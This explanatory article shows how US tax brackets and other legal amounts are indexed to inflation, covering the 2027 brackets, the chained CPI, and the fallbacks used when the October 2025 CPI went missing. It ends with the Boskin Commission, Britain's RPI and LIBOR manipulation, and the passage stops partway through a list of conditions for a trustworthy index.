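Section 1(f) of the tax code sets the rules for indexing income tax brackets to inflation. The formula uses the index's average over a year and is applied in three steps.

The formula first averages the twelve monthly price index figures from September through August. The 1981 Act had used a year ending in September, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 moved the end to August. Because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the August index in September, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has time to calculate the new limits and prepare forms before January. Averaging also keeps one unusual month from setting the brackets for a whole year, though each month still counts for a twelfth of the average. The average for 2027 lacks a figure for October 2025 because the Bureau could not collect most prices that month, as The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month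 Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) explains.

The second step is to compare that average with the base year's. The U.S. Code defines the adjustment as the percentage, "if any", by which the new figure exceeds the old one. The clause on merger filing fees uses the same words, which give the same limited protection against falling prices.

The third step is rounding. Unlike the FTC, the IRS rounds down, which slightly favors the government.

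Pomerleau's *It Matters How Tax Brackets are Adjusted* works through one bracket for tax year 2015. The top of the 10 percent bracket for a single person was $7,000 in the base year, 2002. The average CPI-U was 178.68 for 2002 and 235.69 for 2014.

**$7,000 × 235.69 ÷ 178.68 = $9,233**

The published limit for a single taxpayer was $9,225. Counsel Stack's *Tax imposed* records in its notes on the statute that the married couple's limit for this bracket is rounded down to a multiple of $50. The base amount for couples was $14,000, so the formula gives about $18,467, which rounds down to $18,450, and the single taxpayer's limit is half of that. Rounding lowered the single taxpayer's limit by about $8, which added roughly 40 cents in tax because the next rate was only 5 points higher.

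### The 2027 brackets

The IRS announced the limits for tax year 2027 on November 5, 2026. Its release, IR-2026-133, covers almost 70 tax provisions, and a longer document, Revenue Procedure 2026-35, gives the details (IRS, 2026). *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the new brackets.

| Rate | Single: taxable income above | Married couple filing jointly: taxable income above |
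|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 |
| 12% | $12,800 | $25,600 |
| 22% | $52,025 | $104,050 |
| 24% | $109,125 | $218,250 |
| 32% | $208,325 | $416,650 |
| 35% | $264,550 | $529,100 |
| 37% | $661,375 | $793,650 |

In 2026, the 22 percent rate started at $50,400 for a single person, according to The Tax Adviser's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2026*. The new limit is 3.2 percent higher. The standard deduction, which most people subtract before applying the brackets, rose from $16,100 to $16,600 for a single person. Some other amounts, such as the deduction for tips, have no inflation adjustment.

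The result for an ordinary taxpayer is close to what supporters promised in 1981. According to an Associated Press calculation in ABC News' *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (2026), a single person earning $60,000 owes $5,020 in tax in 2026. Suppose this person gets a 3.2 percent raise, to $61,920. Under the 2027 rules the tax is about $5,182, which is 8.4 percent of income, the same share as before. Under the 2026 rules it would have been about $5,250. Indexing saves this taxpayer $68, and the saving grows by a similar amount each year that prices keep rising.

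The brackets don't match inflation exactly because the index lags. The 2027 brackets reflect average prices for the year that ended in August 2026, but they apply to income earned through December 2027. The brackets are too low for the year they apply to when inflation speeds up, and taxpayers get a small tax cut when it slows down.

Altig and Carlstrom (1991), in *Bracket Creep in the Age of Indexing*, tested how much the lag in indexing matters. They applied the inflation of 1971 to 1989 and the tax rates of 1989 to families whose real incomes never changed. Inflation would have raised the average rate on the last dollar of income by 25.2 percent with fixed brackets and by 1.3 percent with the lagged indexing of the 1981 Act. At a steady 4 percent inflation, incomes stay about 4 percent ahead of the brackets.

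Altig and Carlstrom still thought the remaining creep harmed the economy. In their model, 4 percent inflation left long-run output 1.2 percent lower than if the same revenue had been raised through higher tax rates. That seems a very large effect for a lag of about a year, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond to taxes. The comparison using actual inflation is better evidence, and it suggests that indexing removed most of the problem.

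### Joining the old index to the new one

In December 2017, after a long dispute over whether the CPI-U overstated inflation, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act replaced it with the chained CPI. Many amounts in the tax code had base years, such as 1992, from before the chained index existed, so the drafters had no chained value to use for those years. They also could not divide a new chained figure by an old CPI-U figure, because the two series use different scales.

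Their solution was to join the series at 2016. The statute takes the CPI-U for the old base year and multiplies it by the ratio of the two indexes in 2016, which converts it to the chained scale. For an amount with a 1992 base, the calculation comes to this:

**adjustment ratio = (CPI-U in 2016 ÷ CPI-U in 1992) × (chained CPI now ÷ chained CPI in 2016)**

The CPI-U therefore covers inflation up to 2016, and the chained index covers inflation since then. The switch caused no sudden change in any amount, and nobody had to recalculate earlier years. For an amount with a 2016 base, the CPI-U cancels out, leaving only the chained index.

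The Act also set new brackets and indexed them to inflation from a 2017 base year. In 2025, according to Counsel Stack's notes, Congress kept that base year only for the upper brackets, so the limits of the 10 and 12 percent brackets went back to a 2016 base and gained an extra year of inflation adjustment. This permanently cut taxes without changing any rate or base amount.

### Which version of the chained CPI counts

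The CPI-U suits tax law partly because the Bureau rarely changes a figure after publishing it. But for the chained CPI, the Bureau publishes an initial estimate, then interim revisions, and a final value after about a year. If the tax code did not specify which version to use, taxpayers could argue over which one set their brackets, and a revision might change the tax they owed on income they had already earned.

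The law uses the latest values available when the Bureau first publishes the August figure, and later revisions do not change that year's brackets. McClelland shows that the 7.1 percent adjustment for 2023 used data as they stood in September 2022 for the new average, and data as they stood in September 2021 for the previous year's average.

One drawback is that the calculation is harder to check. The Bureau replaces its early estimates with final ones, so anyone reproducing an old adjustment has to find the earlier values in an archive.

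The early estimates have been accurate enough for indexing tax brackets. McClelland calculated the adjustments for 2012 through 2022 using the data available at the time, then again using final values. On average the two differed by 0.01 percentage points, while the CPI-U differed from the final chained index by 0.25 points. Exceptions include the 2013 adjustment, for which the CPI-U came closer to the final chained figure than the early chained estimates did.

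### Why a fixed base year contains the errors

CBO's *Use an Alternative Measure of Inflation to Index Some Parameters*, written before the switch, notes that measuring every adjustment from an earlier base year keeps errors from carrying over into the next year's brackets. Even small errors would matter if each one carried over.

Suppose a bracket limit is $10,000 when the index is 100. The final index values for the next three years are 102, 104 and 106, but each year's first estimate is 0.2 too high. With a fixed base, the third year's limit is $10,000 × 106.2 ÷ 100, or $10,620. The correct limit is $10,600, so the result is $20 too high, entirely because of the error in the third year's estimate.

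If the law instead multiplied last year's limit by the latest estimate divided by last year's final value, the three ratios would be 102.2 ÷ 100, 104.2 ÷ 102 and 106.2 ÷ 104, and the third year's limit would be $10,661. The error would triple because the limit would still include the first two years' errors, which are never removed.

The 2027 figures seem to include a correction of this kind. In Newsroom America's list, an employer childcare credit rose from $500,000 to $515,943.67. The IRS evidently did not round that amount, so its increase of about 3.189 percent is the one-year rise in the index on current data. The income at which the 24 percent rate begins for couples rose more, from $211,400 to $218,250. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference, because even if the 2026 threshold had been almost $211,450 before rounding, a 3.189 percent rise would have taken it only to about $218,193.

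This probably happened because the Bureau's early estimates for the year to August 2025 were between 0.03 and 0.07 percent too low. The 2026 brackets would then have been slightly too low, and the 2027 brackets, calculated afresh from the base year, made up the shortfall. The error lasted only one year, though nobody gets a refund for 2026.

### A quarter of a point a year

Even with a fixed base year, a lasting difference in growth between two indexes compounds. CBO expected the chained CPI to grow 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly than the CPI-U. Over ten years, a bracket limit of $100,000 would grow to about $128,000 if it were indexed to a CPI-U rising 2.5 percent a year, but only to about $124,900 if it were indexed to a chained CPI rising 2.25 percent a year. Anyone with an income between those two figures would be in a higher bracket under the chained CPI.

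In the same document, the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff estimated that switching in January 2017 would raise $2.9 billion in the first year, $32.2 billion in the tenth, and about $157 billion over the ten years.

Pomerleau compared one taxpayer's bills under the chained index and the CPI-U from 2003 to 2015. The taxpayer earned $30,000 in 2003 and got a $1,500 raise every year. The chained index added $8.75 to the tax bill in 2004, $168.75 in 2015, and $533.75 in total over the period. Much of the increase came at the end, because the taxpayer reached the 25 percent bracket in 2014 under the chained index and a year later under the CPI-U.

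Congress voted for the switch to the new index with published estimates of the revenue it would raise. But it voted only once, in a law that lowered most people's rates, and the switch had almost no effect in its first year. The new index was permanent from the start, while most of the law's individual tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. The later, larger tax increases from the switch needed no further vote, and no legislator had to defend them as a tax rise.

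The actual gain to the Treasury has probably been less steady than estimated. When demand shifts suddenly, people may buy more of the goods whose prices are rising, and the chained index can then grow faster than the CPI-U. McClelland found that this happened in 2008 and 2021. For tax year 2022, the switch gave taxpayers a larger adjustment than the old index would have.

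## What happens when the statistic is missing or wrong?

The US government published no overall consumer price index for October 2025. Its funding lapsed on October 1, the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended most work on the index until November 12, and nobody collected October's prices. On November 21, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025), the Bureau canceled the October report. Treasury bonds, private swaps, civil fines and tax brackets all used the October figure. The effect on each depended mostly on whether someone had already written a rule for a missing figure.

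### Why the Bureau did not fill the gap

The Bureau of Labor Statistics could have asked shops in November what they had charged in October. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that this would have been costly and possibly inaccurate, because the Bureau's surveys do not rely on people's memories. Staff also had only the second half of November to collect that month's prices.

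The Bureau of Labor Statistics still needed a working figure for October, because it calculates each month's index from the change since the month before. When a price is missing, its software uses prices of similar items from the same month, or reuses the last price collected if there are none. For most goods and services, there were no October prices to use, so the software reused September's. November's prices then showed two months of change, which brought the index for those items back to about the right level, but the rent index took longer to recover.

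Economists know better ways to estimate a missing month. The Bureau said it didn't use one because outsiders might have seen a last-minute judgment as manipulation, the software would have needed rebuilding and testing, and a new method would have required public notice and comment. The Cleveland Fed filled the gap in its inflation-forecasting model with the model's own estimates, which it could do freely because nobody's tax bill or fine depends on its forecasts.

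Because of the gap, the Bureau averaged 11 months instead of 12 to get the annual index for 2025. As The Rational Moderate explains, the Bureau also could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026, because it had no October 2025 figure for comparison.

### The Treasury's formula

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are government bonds whose principal, the amount the government owes, rises and falls with the CPI-U. The September index sets the principal on December 1, the October index sets it on January 1, and it changes in equal daily steps in between. Without an October figure, the Treasury could not have calculated what it owed on most days in December.

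The terms of the bonds covered this. Tipswatch (2025), a blog about inflation-linked investments, quotes the rule. If the index for a month has not appeared by the last day of the following month, the Treasury announces a substitute based on the last available twelve-month change. The CPI-U had risen from 315.301 in September 2024 to 324.800 in September 2025, a ratio of about 1.0301. The twelfth root of that ratio is the steady monthly growth that would produce it, about 0.248 percent. Applying one month of that growth to September's index gives the substitute:

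**324.800 × (324.800 ÷ 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604**

The Treasury Department announced this number on November 26 in *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025), and said it would use the number to calculate payments even if the Bureau later published a real one. A Tipswatch reader had independently worked out the same figure.

The substitute was probably too high. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* gives the November index as 324.122, lower than both the substitute and September's actual figure. The bonds' principal therefore fell every day in January. For each $1,000 originally borrowed, the principal of a 30-year bond due in April 2028 fell from $2,013.13 on January 1 to $2,004.26 on January 31.

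This hardly mattered for most holders. The principal depends on the ratio of the current index to the index when the bond began, so the error in the October figure disappears once that figure drops out of the calculation. But some bonds matured on January 15, when the October substitute still had slightly more weight than the November index, and the final payments on those bonds will not be corrected.

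For seasonal adjustment, the Bureau replaced the missing October figure with the geometric mean of the September and November figures. The same method applied to the overall index gives about 324.46 for October. With that number, a ten-year bond maturing on January 15 would have paid about $1,364.87 for each $1,000 originally borrowed, instead of $1,367.51. The difference, roughly $2.64, is an upper estimate because incomplete rent data made the November index too low.

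### Two formulas for swaps

In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. Banks and investors use swaps to protect themselves against inflation or to bet on it. Many of the contracts follow definitions written by ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, which had its own formula for a missing index. It takes the index for the same month a year earlier and applies the latest twelve-month change. The October 2024 index was 315.664, so the formula gives:

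**315.664 × (324.800 ÷ 315.301) = 325.174**

This is lower than the Treasury's number because the two formulas handle seasonal price changes differently. The Treasury's formula spreads a year's inflation evenly over twelve months, while ISDA's in effect repeats the previous year's change from September to October, which was only about 0.12 percent. ISDA's is probably the better estimate for an index without seasonal adjustment, and the low November figure supports this.

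The 0.13 percent gap can still be worth arguing over. On a one-year swap covering $100 million and ending with the October index, the Treasury's formula would make the inflation payment about $136,000 larger.

ISDA's *The CPI Quandary* (2025) explains that the formula depended on where a swap was held. Clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and guarantee payment, had adopted ISDA's formula. Swaps held directly between two parties typically used the Treasury's number first and ISDA's formula as a backup. If a bank had offset its Treasury bonds with cleared swaps, the two might therefore no longer match exactly.

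These rules covered swaps that were ending. A new swap also needs a starting index, and dealers had no agreed rule for choosing one. They would begin to need an October figure on November 28, a week after the Bureau canceled the report. ISDA convened a working group, which recommended the Treasury's method for all new swaps so that they would match the bond market. The recommendation was voluntary, but dealers had a strong incentive to follow it because two starting values would have made prices hard to compare.

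### No formula for civil penalties

Federal agencies can fine companies for breaking rules on workplace safety, trade sanctions, merger notification and much else. A 2015 law requires them to raise the maximum fines each year in line with the October CPI-U, so that inflation does not weaken the deterrent. The law has no fallback rule for a year when the October figure is missing.

On April 17, 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) canceled the year's adjustment. In memorandum M-26-11, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts. OMB argued in a footnote that the law tells agencies to use October's data and provides no alternative for a year without any, so they have no authority to calculate the adjustment another way. OMB also concluded that trying to do so would create "significant and disruptive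 litigation risks".

This reading is open to challenge, because the law requires agencies to adjust the fines every year and the Treasury had already published a substitute for the same index and month. But the Treasury's number came from the terms of its bonds, which don't cover fines. A company fined at a higher maximum could have argued that no law authorized it, and it might well have won. Leaving the fines alone was safer for OMB, because no company would have had reason to sue over being fined at the old maximum.

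The freeze applied across the government. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that it affected penalties including those for violating sanctions, export controls and arms-trafficking rules. AIHA's *DOL Cancels This Year's Inflation Adjustment to Civil Penalties* (2026) reports that the Labor Department kept its workplace and mine safety penalties at their 2025 levels. The maximum fine for failing to notify a merger also stayed the same, although the merger threshold rose as usual.

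The missed adjustment would have been only about 3 percent, and the previous one was about 2.6 percent. The larger problem is that the 2027 adjustment also needs the missing October 2025 figure, because the law measures each adjustment from one October to the next. If OMB applies the same reasoning again, the next possible adjustment will be in 2028 and will cover only inflation after October 2026.

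The fines would then permanently miss two years of inflation adjustments, worth almost 7 percent of their value, judging by the twelve-month inflation rates of 3.0 percent for September 2025 and 3.7 percent for September 2026. The Labor Department has promised a thorough review of its penalties in 2027, following OMB's guidance, but a review does not supply the missing number. A formula with a fixed base year would have made up the missed adjustments as soon as the Bureau published its next October index.

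### An average with a month missing

Income tax brackets follow a twelve-month average of the chained CPI, so one missing month had much less effect on them. The average for 2027 ran from September 2025 through August 2026, which included the missing month, October 2025. The IRS could estimate October's figure or average the other eleven months.

The IRS's published methods suggest that it would use the eleven-month average. For a medical billing rule that uses the CPI-U, the IRS defines a yearly average as the average of the monthly figures "published" by the Bureau for the twelve months ending in August. Read literally, that definition leaves out any month for which the Bureau published no figure. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-24* (2026), which sets the 2027 limits for health savings accounts, does not explain how the agency treated October.

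Leaving October out of the average makes little difference. It raises the average slightly, because October came near the start of the period, when prices were lower. If prices rose steadily by about 3.4 percent over the year, the eleven-month average would be about 0.12 percent higher than the twelve-month average. The 22 percent bracket for a single person, which starts at $52,025 in 2027, would start about $60 higher than it should, and a taxpayer in that bracket would save about $6.

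Rounding alone could hide or exaggerate a difference of that size in the published amounts. Higham (2026), in *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes*, reports a standard deduction of $24,925 for heads of household, such as many single parents. An error of 0.12 percent in that amount is about $30, and the deduction moves in steps of $25. Bloomberg Tax's September projection of a 3.2 percent rise in the brackets, reported in CBS News' *See how your income tax bracket could change for 2027*, was correct to the nearest tenth of a percent.

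The chained index depends on what people buy as well as what they pay, so it is also missing spending data. The Census Bureau, which surveys household spending for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collected none in October and November 2025. The statisticians met publicly with outside experts in May 2026 to discuss how to fill the gap. Later revisions to the index will not change the 2027 brackets, because the tax code specifies which version counts.

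### Six months of low rents

The Bureau did publish indexes for November 2025 through March 2026, but they were slightly wrong because of their housing component. The Bureau divides its sample of rented homes into six groups and surveys one group each month, so it surveys each home every six months. It then takes the sixth root of the group's six-month change in rent as the change for one month.

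The group due to be surveyed in October had last been surveyed in April. The software reused April's rents for October, so it compared them with themselves, and the rent index did not change that month. From November through March the index grew at the rates measured in the other five groups, but from a starting point that was too low.

Two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Mark Bowman and Craig Brown, later tested several ways of estimating the missing rents. The published rent index for October was 0.24 to 0.53 percent lower than those methods implied. The index for owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, was 0.27 to 0.59 percent lower. Both indexes stayed low until April 2026, when the Bureau surveyed the October group again. The published rent index for April was 445.029, within the alternatives' range of 445.021 to 445.101.

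The two housing indexes make up about a third of the CPI-U, so the whole index was probably 0.1 to 0.2 percent too low during those months. A rule that used a single month in that period would have included the full error. The final value of the bonds that matured on January 15 included a little under half of it, because the November index had a weight of 14/31. The tax brackets included about the same share, because only five of the eleven available months were affected. The error lowered the brackets, while leaving out October raised them, so the two effects partly canceled out.

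The low figures will also make twelve-month inflation rates for November 2026 through March 2027 look slightly too high, because the Bureau will compare correct figures with ones that were too low. A yearly adjustment based on any of those calendar months would be too small the first year and make up the difference the next. The fines avoided that pattern only because their adjustment uses October, which had no figure.

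### Why the merger thresholds rose on time

The shutdown did not stop the FTC from publishing the 2026 merger thresholds on January 16. The thresholds are adjusted using GNP for the year ending in September 2025, a period that ended the day before funding lapsed. The Commerce Department still had to compile the last quarter's figures, but the schedule left more than three months to do it.

GNP is also easier to reconstruct than a price index. Companies keep records of their sales and payrolls, and statisticians can collect much of this late. A shop may have no record of what a coat cost on a particular day in October, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not try to collect prices afterward.

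The merger law has no fallback rule for GNP, so a longer shutdown could still have left the FTC with the same choice OMB faced.

### What a good fallback rule needs

The responses to the missing October index differed in what they used and when they settled it.

| Use of the October index | What replaced it | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds | 325.604 | The terms of the bonds |
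| Cleared swaps that were ending | 325.174 | ISDA's definitions, adopted by clearing houses |
| New swaps | 325.604 | A voluntary recommendation in November 2025 |
| The Bureau's 2025 average | An average of 11 months | The Bureau, after the shutdown |
| Maximum civil fines | Nothing | OMB's memorandum in April 2026 |

The Treasury's rule worked well because it left little to decide. It applies after a set date, whether the figure is late or will never appear, and it uses only numbers that are already public, so anyone can check the result, as the reader of Tipswatch did. The Treasury therefore did not have to choose a number that would change its own debts. Choosing one would have invited the suspicion of manipulation that worried the Bureau.

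Having a formula mattered much more than how precise it was. The Treasury's and ISDA's numbers differed by only 0.13 percent, but the 2015 law had no formula, so the fines missed an adjustment of about 3 percent.

A fallback rule also has to cover every use of the index. ISDA's definitions covered the end of a swap but not the start, and the civil-penalty law uses each October figure twice, first as the new value and then as the next year's base. Drafters can find such gaps by removing one month's figure from the data and working through every calculation that uses it.

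Whether a substitute should be final depends on what the number is used for. The Treasury never replaces its substitute when calculating payments, so buyers and sellers know that nobody will reopen a settled trade. It does use the real figure, if one arrives, to calculate any later substitute. Similarly, a substitute can be used to determine who has a duty under a threshold this year, and a formula with a fixed base can use the real figures next year. Nobody then has to undo an old filing, and the error does not last.

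Keeping last year's number is also a fallback, and it favors some parties over others. Frozen fines favor companies that break the rules. A frozen merger threshold would bring more deals under the law as the economy grew, so companies would want it updated and might sue to make that happen. A legislature that wants the old number to stay in force should say so in the statute, because otherwise an agency or a court will have to decide.

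Both formulas assume that the next month will resemble the past year, which is reasonable for consumer prices. If the Bureau had published nothing for a year after September 2025, the Treasury's formula would have put the September 2026 index at about 334.6. With actual inflation of 3.7 percent, the index was about 336.8, so the error would have been less than 1 percent.

The same formula would be much less reliable for a quantity that grows quickly and unevenly. If the quantity had doubled over the past year and then stopped growing, the formula would overstate it by 19 percent after three months of missing data and by 41 percent after six.

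## Who is trusted to calculate the index, and what happens when the method is disputed?

A fallback rule helps when a number is missing, but not when the number arrives on time and many people think it is wrong. Price indexes are often disputed in this way because statisticians have to make debatable choices, such as how to count a product that costs more but works better, and each choice moves money between taxpayers, pensioners and the government. Laws rely on these indexes anyway. Why this usually works, and how it can fail, is clearest in the disputes over the US CPI, Britain's Retail Prices Index, and LIBOR, an interest rate based on figures that banks supplied themselves.

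### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee asked a group of economists, chaired by the former presidential adviser Michael Boskin, to study the CPI. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the index overstated the rise in living costs by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Slightly under a third of federal spending was indexed to consumer prices, as were the tax brackets. CBO estimated that an error of that size would add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

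| Cause of the overstatement | Points a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between kinds of goods | 0.15 | Bananas instead of apples |
| Shoppers switch between varieties | 0.25 | One type of apple instead of another |
| Shoppers switch to cheaper stores | 0.10 | Discount chains |
| New and better products | 0.60 | Cell phones, which entered the index a decade or more late |

Few critics disputed the figures for switching between goods, but most attacked the 0.60. To reach it, the commission divided the index into 27 categories and estimated the error in each, from zero in eight of them to 5.6 points a year for appliances and electronics. Where nobody had studied a product, the commission used the findings for a similar one, for instance applying those for computers and televisions to electronic toys.

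The Bureau of Labor Statistics objected that it could not base a monthly index on such judgments. In *Politics and Federal Statistics*, Janet Norwood, who had led the Bureau under three presidents, quotes its reply that its methods had to be "objective, reproducible, and verifiable". Some economists also thought the Bureau was already adjusting too much for quality, according to The New York Review of Books. Others thought the commission had undervalued new products.

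Gordon (2006), a member of the commission, defends the estimates in *The Boskin Commission Report*. Gordon argues that assuming an unstudied category has no error is also a guess, and often a worse one. That is a good argument about measurement, but it doesn't fully answer the Bureau. When a number determines people's benefits, the agency has to be able to show how it calculated that number, and if the method requires fresh judgment every month, people may suspect that somebody chose the answer to save money.

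Gordon later revised the figures. New research on dresses and rents suggested that the index had sometimes understated inflation, so he cut the 0.60 estimate to about 0.4. But the effect of consumers switching between kinds of goods was more than twice as large as the commission had thought. These corrections partly offset each other, and the revised total for 1995 and 1996 was 1.2 to 1.3 points, close to the original 1.1.

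The error also can't have been constant. Gordon calculates that if the indexes had overstated inflation by 1.5 points a year since 1569, the median income in 1569 would have been $5.60 in today's money, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. The remedy that attracted most interest in Congress was to keep the CPI and subtract a set amount from it each year, but the right amount to subtract would keep changing.

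Congress came fairly close to adopting that remedy but never did. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposal to Trim Inflation Index Meets an Eager, and Wary, Congress* reports that 46 senators had voted the year before to trim the annual Social Security increase by half a point. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, fought the idea hard. Some politicians preferred to pressure the statisticians. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich threatened to "zero them out" and move their work elsewhere if they did not fix the index within about 30 days, and another proposal would have funded the Bureau only if it lowered the CPI. Norwood told the Senate Finance Committee that the real question was whether the country could afford the indexation it had promised.

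GAO's *Consumer Price Index* (2000) counts seven changes the Bureau made to its methods between December 1996 and June 1999. The most important was a new way of averaging prices within categories, which accounted for consumers switching between varieties. It covered about 61 percent of consumer spending and slowed the index's growth by roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. The Bureau also began updating the basket every two years instead of about every ten.

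### A second index for legislators to choose

To deal with switching between kinds of goods, the Bureau needed a different formula. Cashell (2008), in *The Chained Consumer Price Index*, explains it with two products. Beer falls from $4 to $2 and wine rises from $10 to $19. At first people spend 40 percent of their money on beer and 60 percent on wine. A fixed basket uses those shares throughout:

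**0.40 × (2 ÷ 4) + 0.60 × (19 ÷ 10) = 1.34**

Prices therefore appear to have risen 34 percent. But people now buy more beer and less wine, and the spending shares have become 24 and 76 percent. The chained formula uses the average of the old and new shares, 32 and 68 percent, as exponents:

**(2 ÷ 4)^0.32 × (19 ÷ 10)^0.68 = 1.24**

The increase is now 24 percent. Cashell gives 17.5 percent, which seems to be an arithmetic error. Readers can catch it because Cashell also gives the prices and the formula.

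The Bureau has to revise the chained figures as spending data arrive, but it never revises the CPI-U. It therefore kept the old formula in the CPI-U and published the chained CPI as a separate index, with data going back to December 1999.

Legislators then had to choose which index to use. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested in 2004 that they consider the chained CPI for automatic adjustments. Congress adopted it for tax brackets in 2017, but Social Security still follows an older index. Publishing both indexes let the statisticians improve their measurement without deciding anyone's taxes or benefits. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, estimates that even the chained CPI overstates inflation by 0.4 points a year, compared with 0.7 for the CPI.

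Never revising an index also preserves its mistakes. In 1985 the Bureau changed how the index behind Social Security measured homeowners' costs. The old method had pushed the index 4.7 percent too high, but the Bureau did not correct the earlier values, so the index stayed too high. The Boskin Commission cites a Treasury estimate that this error had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996. A formula with a fixed base year would not remove such an error if the base year came before the error, because the mistake is in the index itself.

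### The British index that was too widely used to fix

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) had a worse flaw, and the authorities knowingly left it in place. The Office for National Statistics (2018), which compiles the RPI, calls it "a very poor measure of general inflation". The best-known problem is the Carli formula, which takes the simple average of price changes. Suppose one product rises from £10 to £12.50 and then returns to £10, while another falls from £20 to £10 and then returns to £20. In the first period, the prices change by factors of 1.25 and 0.5, which average 0.875. In the second, they change by factors of 0.8 and 2, which average 1.4.

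**0.875 × 1.4 = 1.225**

The index has risen 22.5 percent, although both prices are back where they started. The Jevons formula, which most statisticians prefer, multiplies the two factors and takes the square root, so its index returns to exactly 1.

Canada dropped the Carli formula in 1978. In Britain, the formula's overstatement of inflation became hard to ignore after 2010, when the Office changed how it collected clothing prices and nearly doubled the formula's effect. For around 20 items of clothing, the Carli index implied that prices had at least doubled when the typical price had risen by at most about 50 percent. The formula added about 0.7 points a year to RPI inflation, and other differences brought the gap between RPI and the Office's preferred index to about one point. Over 20 years, a gap of that size matters to a pensioner, because a £10,000 pension rising by 3 percent a year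 reaches about £18,060, but at 2 percent it reaches only £14,860.

The head of the Office consulted users in 2012 and decided the following January to leave the formula unchanged, because users valued an unbroken series for long-term contracts and government bonds. HM Treasury's *Statement following the National Statistician’s announcement on the Retail Prices Index* assured investors that payments on existing inflation-linked bonds would still follow the RPI. Two months later the UK Statistics Authority (2013), the independent body that oversees official figures, withdrew the RPI's status as a National Statistic, a mark of quality. The Office still publishes the index but discourages people from using it.

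The law made the RPI unusually hard to correct. A 2007 Act obliges the UK Statistics Authority to keep producing it. The Authority also needed the finance minister's consent for any change that the Bank of England judged to be fundamental and seriously harmful to the holders of certain government bonds. The Authority's *Exemption for ONS from Principle 2 Practice 7* (2015) releases the RPI from the usual duty to correct published errors promptly.

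The government also had several indexes to choose from. From 2011 it raised most welfare benefits and public pensions by the lower Consumer Prices Index, while the interest on student loans kept following the RPI. Each choice could be defended separately, but together they saved the government money. If a law lets officials pick a new index each year, they can change the result without altering any statistic.

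### The RPI in court

Employers with RPI-linked pension schemes wanted to switch to a lower index too, and whether they could depended on the wording of scheme rules written decades earlier. The rules of the charity Barnardo's scheme referred to the RPI "or any other replacement adopted by the Trustees", and the charity argued that this let the trustees adopt another index. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that they could do so only if the official statisticians had first replaced the RPI, and the statisticians were still publishing it.

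The telecoms company BT had a broader rule, which allowed a change if the RPI "becomes inappropriate". The Court of Appeal held later that year that the RPI had not become inappropriate for raising pensions, even though it had lost its official status. Criticism from statisticians was therefore not enough to release anyone from the index. Parties who want such criticism to release them have to write that into the contract and say who decides.

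The Authority eventually decided to calculate the RPI using the data and methods of the Office's preferred index. In its response to a consultation, the UK government accepted that the RPI had at times greatly overestimated inflation. But the finance minister would not consent to the change before 2030, when the last of the protected bonds matures. The trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes, which stood to lose income from their bonds, challenged the plan, and the High Court dismissed their case in 2022.

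From February 2030, old contracts will still name the RPI, but the RPI will be calculated differently. Nobody will have to renegotiate thousands of documents, but a decision about statistical method will reduce payments to bondholders and many pensioners without compensation. The American approach of publishing a second index avoids such losses.

### LIBOR and the banks that supplied it

The RPI's flaw was unintentional, but LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was open to deliberate manipulation because the people supplying the figures could profit from them. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow from one another. When the panel had 16 banks, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. This average helped determine payments on mortgages, business loans and derivatives.

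Dropping the extremes gave only limited protection, because one bank could still move the average. Suppose the 16 answers are spaced 0.01 percentage points apart, and the bank with the fifth-highest answer, which counts toward the average, switches to giving the lowest. Its new answer is dropped, but a bank that had been just too low to count takes its place, and the average falls by 0.01 points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth about $250,000.

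Traders at several banks asked their colleagues for submissions that would help their trading positions. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also understated their rates, because a high rate would have suggested they were in trouble. Barclays settled with US and British regulators in 2012 for about $450 million, and other banks later paid billions. Any single submission was hard to prove false, since by then banks made few loans of this kind.

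Regulators tightened the rules, but they could not supply the missing loans, and the main dollar rates ended in June 2023. Many older contracts had fallback rules meant for a rate that went unpublished for a few days. Some required asking banks for quotes, and others reused the last published rate, which would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its term.

Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in 2022 to deal with these contracts. Where a contract had no workable fallback, the Act substituted a rate based on SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by government bonds. These loans are safer than the ones LIBOR covered, so SOFR tends to be lower. The Act therefore added a fixed margin for each length of loan, for example 0.26161 percentage points for three months. Like the 2016 ratio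 in the tax code, the margin prevents a sudden jump. The Act also required courts to disregard clauses that relied on polling banks, and protected people from being sued for using the new rate.

### What makes an index trustworthy

Five conditions seem to matter. One is that the method has to be public, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. LIBOR's method was public, and the administrator even published the rate each bank submitted, but outsiders could not tell whether those rates were honest.

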